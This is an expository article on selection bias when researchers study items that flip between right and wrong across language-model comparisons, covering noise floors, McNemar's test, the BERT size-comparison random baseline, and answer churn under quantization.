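# Selection bias from studying flipped examples in interpretability and model evaluation

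## What a flipped example is and how selecting flips misleads

Researchers usually measure a language model by counting how many questions it gets right on a test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. To find out what a change such as more training, a new version, or a different prompt did to the model, they compare its scores on the same test set before and after. The total can barely move even when the model gains on some questions and loses on others, so researchers often pick out and study the questions whose answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are called flipped examples. They seem especially useful in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the question stays the same while the outcome differs, so whatever differs inside the model ought to explain the new outcome.

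A question flips partly because the model changed and partly by chance, so anything a researcher then measures on the flipped questions also partly reflects chance.

Software for comparing models encourages users to focus on flipped examples. LangChain's *Regression Testing with LangSmith* (2024), a post about the company's testing tool, urges users to drill into the datapoints that behaved differently between two runs, because "there's something interesting happening there". The tool's manual, LangChain's *How to compare experiment results*, describes buttons that show only the runs that got worse or better. Mayerhofer (2025), in *Filters in Compare View*, announced a similar filter for Langfuse, another such tool. Focusing on flips is useful for finding bugs, but it misleads when someone counts the flips as changes, measures an effect on them, or generalises from them to the rest of the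 test set.

### One answer and many answers

An *item* is one question, problem or example in a test set. A model that answers the same item many times will often be right on some tries and wrong on others, because language models normally choose each word at random from a probability distribution. The *correctness probability* of an item is the chance that a given model answers it correctly, over repeated samples. In studies of a training method, the repeats can instead be training runs with different random seeds. Most evaluations record only *single-answer correctness*, which is whether one answer is right or wrong. This is a noisy estimate of the correctness probability, much as one toss is a noisy estimate of a coin's bias. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) built its whole method around this problem.

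When two models, or one model under two conditions, each answer $N$ items once, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Second model wrong | Second model right |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | $a$ | $c$ (positive flips) |
| First model right | $b$ (negative flips) | $d$ |

A *flip* is an item in cell $b$ or cell $c$, and *churn* is the share of items that flip in either direction, $(b+c)/N$. Some papers also count a change from one wrong answer to another, which stays in cell $a$ in this table.

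How many flips should luck alone produce? Suppose the first model has correctness probability $p$ on an item, the second has $q$, and the two answers are independent draws. A negative flip needs a right answer followed by a wrong one, which has probability $p(1-q)$. A positive flip has probability $q(1-p)$. The flip rate for the item is therefore

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

When a model is compared with itself, $q=p$ and the expression becomes $2p(1-p)$. This probability that two runs disagree is zero only if the model is always right or always wrong on the item, and it peaks at one half when $p=0.5$. Its average over the items is the *noise floor*, the expected fraction of items that flip when the same condition is run twice.

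It would be convenient if a real change simply added flips on top of the floor, but the algebra is less kind. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, rewrote the flip rate as the average of the two models' own floors plus the squared difference between them:

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(p-q)^2.$$

Because of the square, a shift of 0.1 in the correctness probability adds only 0.01 to the flip rate. If the researcher measured the floor on the first model only, the flip rate can even fall below it. For an item that improves from $p=0.6$ to $q=0.9$, two runs of the first model disagree 48% of the time, but a run of the first model and a run of the second disagree only 42% of the time. Churn is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since it can be high without any real change and a real improvement can reduce it.

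The measured floor, the rate of flips when nothing is altered, varies widely. Bellibatlu and Singh's team ran a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of sixteen invented cases without altering anything. They counted any change in a yes-or-no decision as a flip, whether or not the decision was correct. They found disagreement in 8.7% of pairs of runs, with rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 chemistry-simulation questions, GPT-5.1's answers to 118 questions (59%) switched between right and wrong over four runs in one configuration.

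Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word, reduces flips between identical runs but doesn't reliably eliminate them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran the same command on Llama-3.1 8B and saw 1.3% of about 25,000 items flip. They attribute this to rounding. The result of adding low-precision numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which depends on the hardware and on which other requests share the batch. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested that explanation on 200 mathematics problems. Between two passes of the same model, 16 verdicts flipped when 64 requests ran at once, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time.

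### Two identical models and 1,000 items

A made-up case shows what happens to someone who studies flips without knowing any of this. Two models are identical. Each answers 1,000 items once. On 400 items the correctness probability is 0.95, on 300 it is 0.5, and on 300 it is 0.05. The expected flips are:

| Items | Correctness probability | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 19 | 19 |
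| 300 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 14.25 | 14.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 on average | 108.25 | 108.25 |

About 108 items go from right to wrong and about 108 from wrong to right, a churn of nearly 22%. On the negative flips the first model scores 100% and the second 0%. It could not be otherwise, since that is how the researcher chose them. Yet if both models answered those 108 items again, each would get about 52% of them right:

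$$\frac{19(0.95)+75(0.5)+14.25(0.05)}{108.25}\approx 0.52.$$

Selecting flips also changes the mix of items. The coin-toss items, those at $p=0.5$, make up 30% of the test set but about 69% of the flips.

All of this happens even though the models do not differ, so the example is a *null baseline*, the result a procedure gives when there is no real effect to find. The example combines four problems that need different remedies.

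Studying flipped examples can lead researchers to count noise as change. A researcher who treats the 108 negative flips as things the second model can no longer do would report 108 losses when there are none. Since the first model got 545 items right, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the second had forgotten a fifth of them. Xu and Yan's team found the same effect in an untrained model, where two passes over their 200 problems gave 9 apparent losses and 6 apparent gains. When they instead estimated each problem's correctness probability from 128 answers, and recorded a change only if it moved clearly past one half, the counts fell to 1 and 0. Researchers can address this problem by collecting more answers per item or by comparing the churn with a measured noise floor.

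Regression to the mean is the tendency of items selected for an extreme noisy score to score less extremely the next time. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper for epidemiologists, notes that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its baseline value. Both problems are severe for flipped items, because a single answer is a very noisy measurement and the researcher selects each item for two answers at opposite extremes.

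Health research has plenty of examples. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people and lead to errors* quotes a letter by Halliday and colleagues about an exercise programme. The programme's evaluators had reported a marked rise in daily steps among the participants who walked least at the start, but there was no control group. People whose step count happens to be low one week tend to walk more in another week even without a programme, so the rise was weak evidence that the programme worked.

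The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose an engineer collects the 108 negative flips, writes a patch for the second model, and tests the patched model on those items. It now gets about 56 of them right, where before it got none. A patch that does nothing would score the same, so the result doesn't show that the patch repaired half the damage. The remedy is a *split-sample estimate*, which selects the items on one set of answers and measures on another. Both models must answer again, because if only the second does, the first keeps its perfect score from the selection and a false gap of 48 points remains.

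**Circular analysis** is using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Neuroscientists, who ran into this problem in brain imaging, also call it double dipping. Suppose the researcher in the example labels every item with 50 attributes, such as its topic, its length or whether it contains a number, and looks for those that distinguish negative flips from positive ones. None of them do, because the direction of each flip is pure chance. But at the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 50 will appear to on average, and if the attributes are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Testing the strongest attribute on the same flips only repeats the result that led the researcher to choose it. On a fresh set of flips, it would pass about one time in twenty, no more often than any other attribute.

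Selecting flipped examples also changes the population being studied. Flipped items are mostly ones on which the model is uncertain, and repeating the experiment doesn't change that. Fresh data therefore doesn't fix this problem, though it works well for the ones described so far.

Suppose half of the coin-toss items contain a negation, against a tenth of the others. Then 22% of the test set contains a negation, but about 38% of the flips do. This difference is real and will reappear in every rerun, so a researcher could easily read it as evidence that the second model has trouble with negation. But the two models are still identical. Negation is more common among the flips because it is more common in items where the models are uncertain, and those items flip more often.

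Selecting flipped examples can also inflate effect sizes. Suppose an intervention raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5 on every item. An item at 50% accuracy rises to 62%, but an item at 95% rises only to 97% because it is already close to the maximum. Across all 1,000 items, accuracy rises by 5.3 points, while on the flipped items, measured with entirely fresh answers, it rises by 9.2. The difference of about 4 points is a *selection gap*, which is the measure on the selected items minus the same measure on all items. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to report the rise on the flipped items as the rise across all items.

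Measured flips do concentrate on questions where the model's answer was nearly tied or already unstable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) presents the options of multiple-choice questions in different orders and counts any change in the chosen option as a flip. Questions flipped far more often when the model's two leading options were close in probability. When a question that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the flipped question had the smaller gap between leading options about 85% of the time in the median case. The pattern held even among questions the model got wrong in every order, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Kübler's group ran a model ten times, with a little randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 5,604 questions never changed between right and wrong. When they later compared the original model with a heavily compressed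 one, 2,116 of the 2,472 flips were on questions that had changed between right and wrong during the ten runs.

Comparing flipped items with unflipped items of similar correctness probability helps avoid this bias. In the example, the negation effect then vanishes, because a random half of the items with a 50% chance of being answered correctly flip. Without this comparison, the results support claims only about uncertain items.

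### What flips are good for

There is a standard statistical test that throws away every item except the flips, and it is perfectly sound. McNemar's test dates from 1947, and Kübler and his coauthors have adapted it for language models. In the table above the first model's accuracy is $(b+d)/N$ and the second's is $(c+d)/N$. Subtract one from the other and $d$ drops out:

$$\frac{b+d}{N}-\frac{c+d}{N}=\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

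Only the flips affect the difference in accuracy. If the models are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the number of negative flips should behave like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of flips in each direction. McNemar's statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, measures how uneven the split is. It exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the models are equally good.

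Selecting flips ruins many other analyses but not this test, because the test counts flips in both directions and compares only the counts. Luck produces right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips at the same rate, so its effect cancels. A researcher who keeps only the right-to-wrong (negative) flips discards the wrong-to-right flips that would have cancelled the effect of luck.

McNemar's test also works with one answer per item. Xu and Yan's group got 15 flips from an untrained model, split 9 to 6. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 61% of the time, so the test finds no significant difference, even though the ratio of losses to gains looks bad. Comparing the models item by item also removes the noise that comes from some items being harder than others. The remaining noise comes mostly from chance in sampling the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM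 Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per item therefore makes a comparison much more precise.

If the second model's chance of answering correctly really improves from 0.5 to 0.6 on each of the 300 coin-toss items in the example, its accuracy rises by 3 points. The expected negative flips fall from 108 to 93, and the expected positive flips rise from 108 to 123, but churn stays at 21.65%. McNemar's statistic on these counts is 4.16, just enough to reject the hypothesis that the models are equally accurate.

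So the test has found a true improvement. But none of the 93 negative flips is on an item where the second model got worse. Sixty are on items where it improved, and the other 33 are on items where nothing changed. Anyone who reads through these flips to learn why the second model fails will be explaining random variation. They will probably find an explanation anyway, because the items are real and the answers contain real mistakes.

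NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, follows a sound step with a doubtful one. It explains McNemar's test well, warns about small samples, and has the program return an "inconclusive" verdict when there are too few flips. Then, if a change is significant but small, it tells users to "inspect the flipped problems". The program prints these problems with a breakdown of which subjects declined most, and by default writes a report with the two models' responses side by side. In the tutorial's walkthrough, each model answers each problem once.

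Inspecting flips is sometimes the right approach. Kübler's team found that one compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B disagreed with the original on 53% of items while accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, which pointed to a bug in the software serving the model. When the damage is that large, most negative flips are genuine, and reading a handful of them is a quick way to find the fault. When the change is small, flips from noise may well outnumber genuine ones. McNemar's test can also miss real changes here, because the counts balance if a model gets better on some items and worse on as many others.

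Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give the best available measure of how well a flip picks out an item that has changed. They put 900 items to three successive GPT models, 50 times per item per model, and called a change reliable if it passed a significance test, with a correction for testing many items, and amounted to at least 20 percentage points. Then they drew one answer per model at random, as an ordinary evaluation would. Over 2,700 comparisons of an item between two models, the single answers produced 396 flips:

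| What 50 answers per model showed | Flips |
|---|---|
| Reliable change in the same direction as the flip | 207 |
| Reliable change in the opposite direction | 18 |
| No practical difference | 51 |
| Inconclusive | 120 |

Just over half of the flips pointed to a change that the fuller data confirmed. Some of the inconclusive ones may be real but smaller changes, so the true share could be higher. Xu and Wu also picked tests on which these models were often right only some of the time, and the proportions could well differ on easier tests. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 produced no flip.

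## Small and large BERT models compared item by item

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Ruiqi Zhong, Dhruba Ghosh, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt asked whether a larger language model does better than a smaller one on every item, or gains on some items and loses on others. They used BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying texts. They showed that when one small model is compared with one large model, most of the items that only the small one gets right can be due to luck, and they worked out how to count the items on which the larger model really does worse.

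BERT is old, and current models are vastly larger than its 340 million parameters (the numbers set during training). The method still works just as well, because it requires only right and wrong answers from several models of each kind.

### Luck in training

BERT learns in two stages. In pretraining, it starts from random parameters and learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text. In finetuning, it trains further on labelled examples of a single task. Both stages involve random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. A finished BERT classifier always gives the same answer for the same text, so any randomness in its answers comes from training. The correctness probability of an item is the chance that a model of a given size, trained from fresh seeds, gets it right.

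Zhong's group pretrained BERT in five sizes, using 10 seeds for each size, and finetuned each pretrained model 5 times on each of three tasks. This gave 50 models per size for each task. In MNLI, the task behind most of their results, a model reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In SST-2 it judges whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The table gives the MNLI accuracies and the share of items on which two models of the same size disagree.

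| Size | Layers | Accuracy | Disagreement, new finetuning seed only | Disagreement, new pretraining seed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 74.3% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 4 | 76.7% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 8 | 78.9% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 12 | 81.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 24 | 83.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

In a naive comparison, Large is worse than Base on 4.5% of the items and better on 7%, for a net gain of 2.5 points. A hasty researcher would collect the 4.5% and look for something that large models can't do.

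But two Base models that differ only in their finetuning seed disagree on about 8% of items, even though their accuracies differ by just 0.1 points. Each model must therefore be right on about half of those items, so about 4% of all items go from right to wrong when the same model is finetuned again. If the pretraining seed changes too, that share rises to about 5.3%, which is more than the share of items that Base got right and Large got wrong.

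The flip rate formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the real change. The noise floors of Base and Large average about 10.35%, and the churn between the two models is 11.5%. The remainder, about 1.15%, is the average squared difference in correctness probability, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.11 per item. The real difference between the two sizes therefore adds only about a tenth of the flips.

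Most of the noise comes from finetuning. For Large on MNLI, Zhong and colleagues put the variance from finetuning at 0.043 and the variance from pretraining at 0.007. For Mini, the figures are 0.036 and 0.017. Someone without the compute to pretrain a model ten times can therefore measure most of the noise by repeating only the finetuning. The noise from finetuning varies between tasks, though. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) finetuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, from five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs agreed on about 98% of items in SST-2 and 96% in QQP, but on only 72% in one version of RTE, a task much like MNLI with far less training data.

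Whether any of this counts as noise depends on the question. Someone about to deploy a particular BERT wants to know what that model does, and its answers are fixed. But a claim that larger models are worse on some item is about the procedure for making them, and any one model is a single draw from that procedure. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs*. They released 25 copies of BERT-Base, pretrained from different seeds, so that other researchers could study the procedure without doing the pretraining themselves. They also supplied a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test items to estimate the uncertainty in an average score. It's the right tool for testing whether one procedure beats another overall, but it doesn't count the items that got worse.

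### The random baseline

With ten pretrained models of each size, a researcher can estimate each item's correctness probability at both sizes and subtract. Call the large models' average minus the small models' average the observed difference. A negative value suggests that the item got worse, but ten models are few enough for some negative values to arise by luck. Zhong's group measured how many by building a comparison in which size can't matter:

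1. Put five of the small models and five of the large ones in group A, and the other five of each in group B.
2. On every item, subtract group B's average accuracy from group A's. This is the mixed difference.
3. Choose a negative threshold $t$, and find the share of items whose mixed difference is at or below $t$. Call this $D'(t)$.
4. Find the share of items whose observed difference is at or below $t$. Call this $\hat D(t)$, and subtract $D'(t)$ from it.

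The two groups have the same make-up, so any gap between them is luck. An example from the published paper has four pretraining seeds per size and three finetuning runs for each. On one item, the numbers of correct runs are:

| Pretraining seed | Mini | Large | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |

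Mini is right in 5 of 12 runs and Large in 9 of 12, so the observed difference is 0.33. The mixed groups are each right in 7 of 12 runs, so the difference between them is zero.

Comparing five small models with the other five small ones would miss the noise in the large models, which is different. The mixed groups contain both kinds of noise in the right proportions, so the mixed difference has exactly the same variance as the observed one and differs only in having an average of zero.

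Let $D$ be the true share of items on which the large size has the lower correctness probability. The theorem states that if all the seeds are independent, then for every threshold $t$,

$$D \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\hat D(t)-D'(t)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repetitions of the whole experiment. In words, the excess of the observed left tail over the mixed one is, on average, no larger than the share of items that truly got worse.

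The simplest case has two models of each size and $t=-1$. Let an item have correctness probability $p$ for small models and $q$ for large ones. The observed difference is $-1$ when both small models are right and both large ones wrong, which has probability $p^2(1-q)^2$. The mixed difference is $-1$ when both models in group A are wrong and both in group B right, which has probability $p(1-p)q(1-q)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

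$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)},$$

the odds of a right answer from a large model over the odds from a small one. If the item didn't get worse, this ratio is at least 1, so the baseline subtracts at least as many false alarms as the item produces. For an item that improves from 0.5 to 0.9, it subtracts nine times as many.

With more models the argument is the same. The observed difference is the number of right answers from large models minus the number from small ones. The mixed difference comes from replacing half of the added large models with small ones, and half of the subtracted small models with large ones. If the large size is at least as good on the item, both replacements tend to lower the total, so the mixed difference is at least as likely to fall below $t$. (The last line of the published proof states this backwards, but the theorem still holds.) Items that didn't get worse therefore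 contribute zero or less to the excess. An item that did get worse contributes at most one, because its contribution is the difference between two probabilities. The total excess therefore can't on average exceed the number of items that got worse.

### How many items got worse

Since the bound holds at every threshold, Zhong's group took the threshold with the largest excess. These are the resulting lower bounds, with all 50 runs of each size treated as independent:

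| Change of size | Direction | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini to Large | Better | 21.4% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Mini to Large | Worse | 5.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Base to Large | Better | 10.1% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Base to Large | Worse | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The runs aren't independent, however. Five models finetuned from the same pretrained model share its strengths and weaknesses, and the theorem can then fail, as the paper shows with a counterexample. Suppose that on some item, one in ten small pretrained models leads to a right answer after every finetuning run, and the other nine never do. Every large pretrained model leads to a right answer in 20% of its runs. Large models are better on average, at 20% against 10%. But if a researcher pretrains two models of each size and finetunes each of them endlessly, there is a 1% chance that both small models are always right, and the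 observed difference is then $-0.8$. The mixed difference never goes below $-0.5$, because each group contains only one small model. So at a threshold of $-0.8$, the baseline gives a false alarm rate of 0 instead of 1%.

To avoid the problem, the researchers combined the predictions of the five finetuned versions of each pretrained model. This left ten independent sets of predictions per size, and slightly changed the question from how individual runs compare to how combined predictions compare. At a threshold of $-0.4$, Large looked worse than Mini on 4.22% of MNLI items, and the mixed groups produced such a difference on 0.35%. The excess is 3.87%, which the paper rounds to 4%. Treating all the runs as independent gives 6%. The overall gain in accuracy is about 10 points.

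Choosing the threshold with the largest excess is itself a selection, and it raises the bound slightly. The paper estimates this bias with a split-sample check, picking the threshold on one resampled set of models and applying it to another. It describes the bias as at most about 10% of the bound. Its detailed results give 9.7% for Mini against Large on MNLI, which would lower the 3.87% bound to about 3.5%, but 14.9% for Base against Large.

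The theorem also holds only on average over repeated experiments, so any single experiment can overshoot. Meinshausen and Rice (2006) had already found a way to guard against this in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*. They were working on a survey that looks for small objects beyond Neptune by watching for stars that briefly dim. The survey would run about 100 billion tests a year, and the astronomers cared more about how many of the dimmings were real than about which ones. Meinshausen and Rice also take the largest excess over chance, but first they subtract a margin for the biggest excess that luck is likely to produce at any threshold. The true share then lies above their bound with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, even after searching for the best threshold. However, their proof requires independent tests, and in the BERT study the same few models answer every item.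 Zhong's theorem does not require independence, because averages add up whether or not the items are related.

More items may have gotten worse than the lower bound indicates, and the bound doesn't measure how much they got worse. The definition of $D$ counts an item that slips from 0.90 to 0.89 as worse, just like one that drops from 1 to 0. The stricter thresholds give more information about the size of the drops. On 0.91% of MNLI items, the observed difference was $-0.9$ or lower, so Mini was almost always right and Large almost always wrong. The mixed groups produced almost no such items.

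### Fisher's test and false discovery control

The textbook approach would be to test each item separately. Fisher's exact test gives each item a p-value, here the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to the large models if they were in fact no worse. With tens of thousands of items, plenty of small p-values will turn up by luck. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the items it picks out. Suppose the researcher accepts a rate of 25%. The procedure looks for the largest share of items whose p-values all lie below 25% of that share. If 4% of the items have p-values below 0.01, they pass, and after taking off a quarter for false alarms the researcher can say that about 3% of items got worse. (The same procedure can be applied to features inside a model instead of test items.)

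Zhong and colleagues began with this approach and later compared it with their own, giving it the false discovery rate that suited it best:

| Pretrained models per size | Mini and Large, random baseline | Mini and Large, Fisher and Benjamini-Hochberg | Base and Large, random baseline | Base and Large, Fisher and Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
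| 10 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |

With two models per size, the lowest p-value that Fisher's test can give is one in six, even when both small models are right and both large ones wrong, so no item can pass. The random baseline does better because it uses the whole test set to estimate how noisy the items are. On most items, the models are either all right or all wrong, and these items rarely produce false alarms. Fisher's test can't use this information because it looks at each item separately. The paper estimates that knowing this beforehand could have saved 80% of the pretraining, which took about 3,840 hours on Google's specialised chips.

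Benjamini-Hochberg gives researchers a list of items. The random baseline was built to give a number, but researchers can also use it to estimate what share of a list is genuine. At the threshold of $-0.4$, the 0.35% from the mixed groups is at most about a twelfth of the 4.22% observed, so on average at least eleven in twelve of the listed items should be genuine. At $-0.9$, nearly all of them should be.

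Researchers in other fields have also used half-and-half splits like this. *Effects of filtering by Present call on analysis of microarray experiments*, a study of gene-expression measurements, combined five samples from each treatment group into two new groups that should show no difference, just as Zhong's group did with models. But *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) reports a warning from Southworth and colleagues that p-values calculated from such balanced splits tend to be too small. Barber and Ramdas (2026) have since put a limit on this error in *Monte Carlo testing*. They proved that for a class of resampling tests, a p-value falls below 5% at most 10% of the time when there is no effect, and they apply the result to balanced permutation tests. The BERT bound avoids this problem because it uses no p-values. It compares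 two shares of items, and its proof needs only each item's probabilities taken separately.

### Were the items mislabelled?

Large models may do worse on some items because the labels are wrong. A model that understands a text better will lose marks wherever the label is mistaken, so the items on which large models do worse should be mislabeled more often than the rest. To check, Zhong judged 100 items per task himself, without knowing which group each item came from. The items were drawn at random from those with a difference of $-0.9$ or lower and from the rest of the test set.

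| Task | Group | Label correct | Debatable but reasonable | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Large worse | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI | Other items | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| SST-2 | Large worse | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Other items | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| QQP | Large worse | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP | Other items | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Bad labels are more common among the items where Large does worse. One MNLI item pairs a correct definition of an interest rate with the statement that it is the total amount borrowed, and the answer key marks the first as implying the second. But most of the labels on these items are correct. In another item, the first text is "Impossible." and the second is "Cannot be done." The first implies the second, and Mini nearly always got this right, but Large nearly always got it wrong.

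The percentages are rough because each group has around 50 items, but the second author repeated the exercise and came to the same conclusion. If about 66% of the 0.91% have correct labels, Mini is clearly better on about 0.6% of MNLI items for reasons other than wrong labels. The reasons are unknown. The authors read the correctly labelled items and found no pattern they could interpret.

### Do gains continue from one size to the next?

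The BERT study also reports "momentum", meaning that an item that improves from Mini to Medium is more likely to improve again from Medium to Large. This is hard to test because both gains depend on the same estimate of Medium's accuracy. If luck makes Medium look too good on an item, the first gain comes out too large and the second too small by the same amount, which lowers the measured correlation between the gains.

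Regression to the mean creates a similar illusion in medicine. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that pressure dropped most in patients who started with the highest readings, but according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

The plain correlation between the two BERT gains was zero. Zhong's group attributed this partly to the limits of the scale, since an item whose accuracy rises from 0 to 1 between Mini and Medium cannot improve further. They sorted the items into ten bands by Medium's estimated accuracy, each 0.1 wide, and calculated the correlation within each band. On MNLI it was positive in all ten, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. For Small, Medium and Base, which are closer in size, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.40.

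Sorting into bands also removes most of the shared error, because Medium's estimate hardly varies within a band. A positive correlation then means that, among items on which Medium scores about the same, Large tends to do better on those where Mini did worse. Some error remains, since items with the same Medium score can still differ in true difficulty. But Mini and Large both tend to do better on the easier items, which makes the first gain smaller and the second larger. This lowers the correlation between the gains, so the remaining error can't explain the positive correlations. *Designing National Forest Inventories for Accurate Estimation of Soil Carbon Change* uses similar reasoning for plots of forest soil measured three times. It takes the change to be real if the changes over the two intervals have a strong positive correlation.

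A more direct remedy would be to use five of the ten pretrained Medium models to calculate the first gain and the other five to calculate the second, so that the two errors are independent. The bands would still be needed to account for the limits of the scale. Momentum is also weak. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation, and the correlations are close to zero in the lowest and highest bands, where most items lie.

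### The naive comparison on newer models

Researchers still make the comparison that Zhong's group warned about. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 standard test problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), the small models had a higher average accuracy than the large ones, by a mean of 28.4 points. Hakim selected these 115 problems because the small models did better on them, but then treats the fact that the gap favours the small models on all 115 as a sign of a systematic effect. The significance tests on the same problems have the same flaw, and the paper has no random baseline to show how many such problems would occur by chance.

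Hakim's explanation is that large models make mistakes by overthinking. When he asked seven of the models for brief answers to the 115 problems, the large models' scores rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' scores fell by 3.1 points. On the selected mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones. The explanation may be right, but regression to the mean would also produce this kind of change. Large models beat small ones on 48.1% of all the problems and lost to them on only 7.7%, so on problems picked because large models did worse, almost any prompt change that altered the answers should narrow the gap somewhat. Hakim also says he chose the large models for this experiment partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, and for that reason he calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

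The 31 models would allow a better test. Splitting the small and the large models evenly between two mixed groups would show how often a gap this large appears when model size plays no part. The theorem would hold only loosely, because these models come from different families, whereas the BERTs were repeated draws from one training procedure. For the brevity experiment, Hakim could pick the problems using half of the models, then use the other half to test both the brevity prompt and a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity.

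## Compressed language models and the answers they change

When BERT models of two sizes disagreed about an item, the cause was usually random variation in training. Compression allows a cleaner comparison because the compressed model is made from the original, usually without new training. Most of the flips it causes are real changes, but they occur mainly on items where the original model was nearly tied between answers.

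The most common way to compress a model is *quantization*, which stores its parameters at lower precision. A parameter normally takes up 16 bits of memory. At 4 bits, it can have only 16 different values. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, used the simplest method. For a typical 4-bit copy, they divided the parameters into groups of 128 neighbours and rounded each parameter to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values, running from the smallest parameter in the group to the largest. More elaborate methods use sample text, called calibration data, to find roundings that change the model's output less.

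### Equal accuracy, different answers

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that this check can miss many changed answers. They quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters in several ways and retested them on standard benchmarks. For most combinations of method, model and task, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Similarly, when they pruned models, removing parameters instead of rounding them, more answers flipped as they removed more parameters, while accuracy barely changed.

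It seems odd that compressing a model should correct as many answers as it spoils. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which makes them more likely to change. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the largest Llama 2 model's top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes also becomes right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

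Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons drawn from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The models ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median absolute change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some items had still flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 MMLU questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

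If flips were equally likely to go either way, 12% churn on 100 items would produce a median accuracy change of about 2.3 points by chance alone. Many of Singh's comparisons use small test sets, so much of the 2.2 points may be noise. The 12% is total churn, with no noise floor subtracted.

### Flips caused by a restart

Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta's group for overlooking that answers flip even without compression. Besides the rerun described earlier, they ran Llama-3.1 8B with different software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. In theory, none of these changes should affect the answers, but each flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of the items.

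Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such effects alongside compression on the same items. They used two models released by Cloudflare, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose from a fixed list of options, such as 77 topics a bank customer might ask about. The models generate no text, so there is no random choice of words. Compressing Clef to 4 bits shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to as little as 17.

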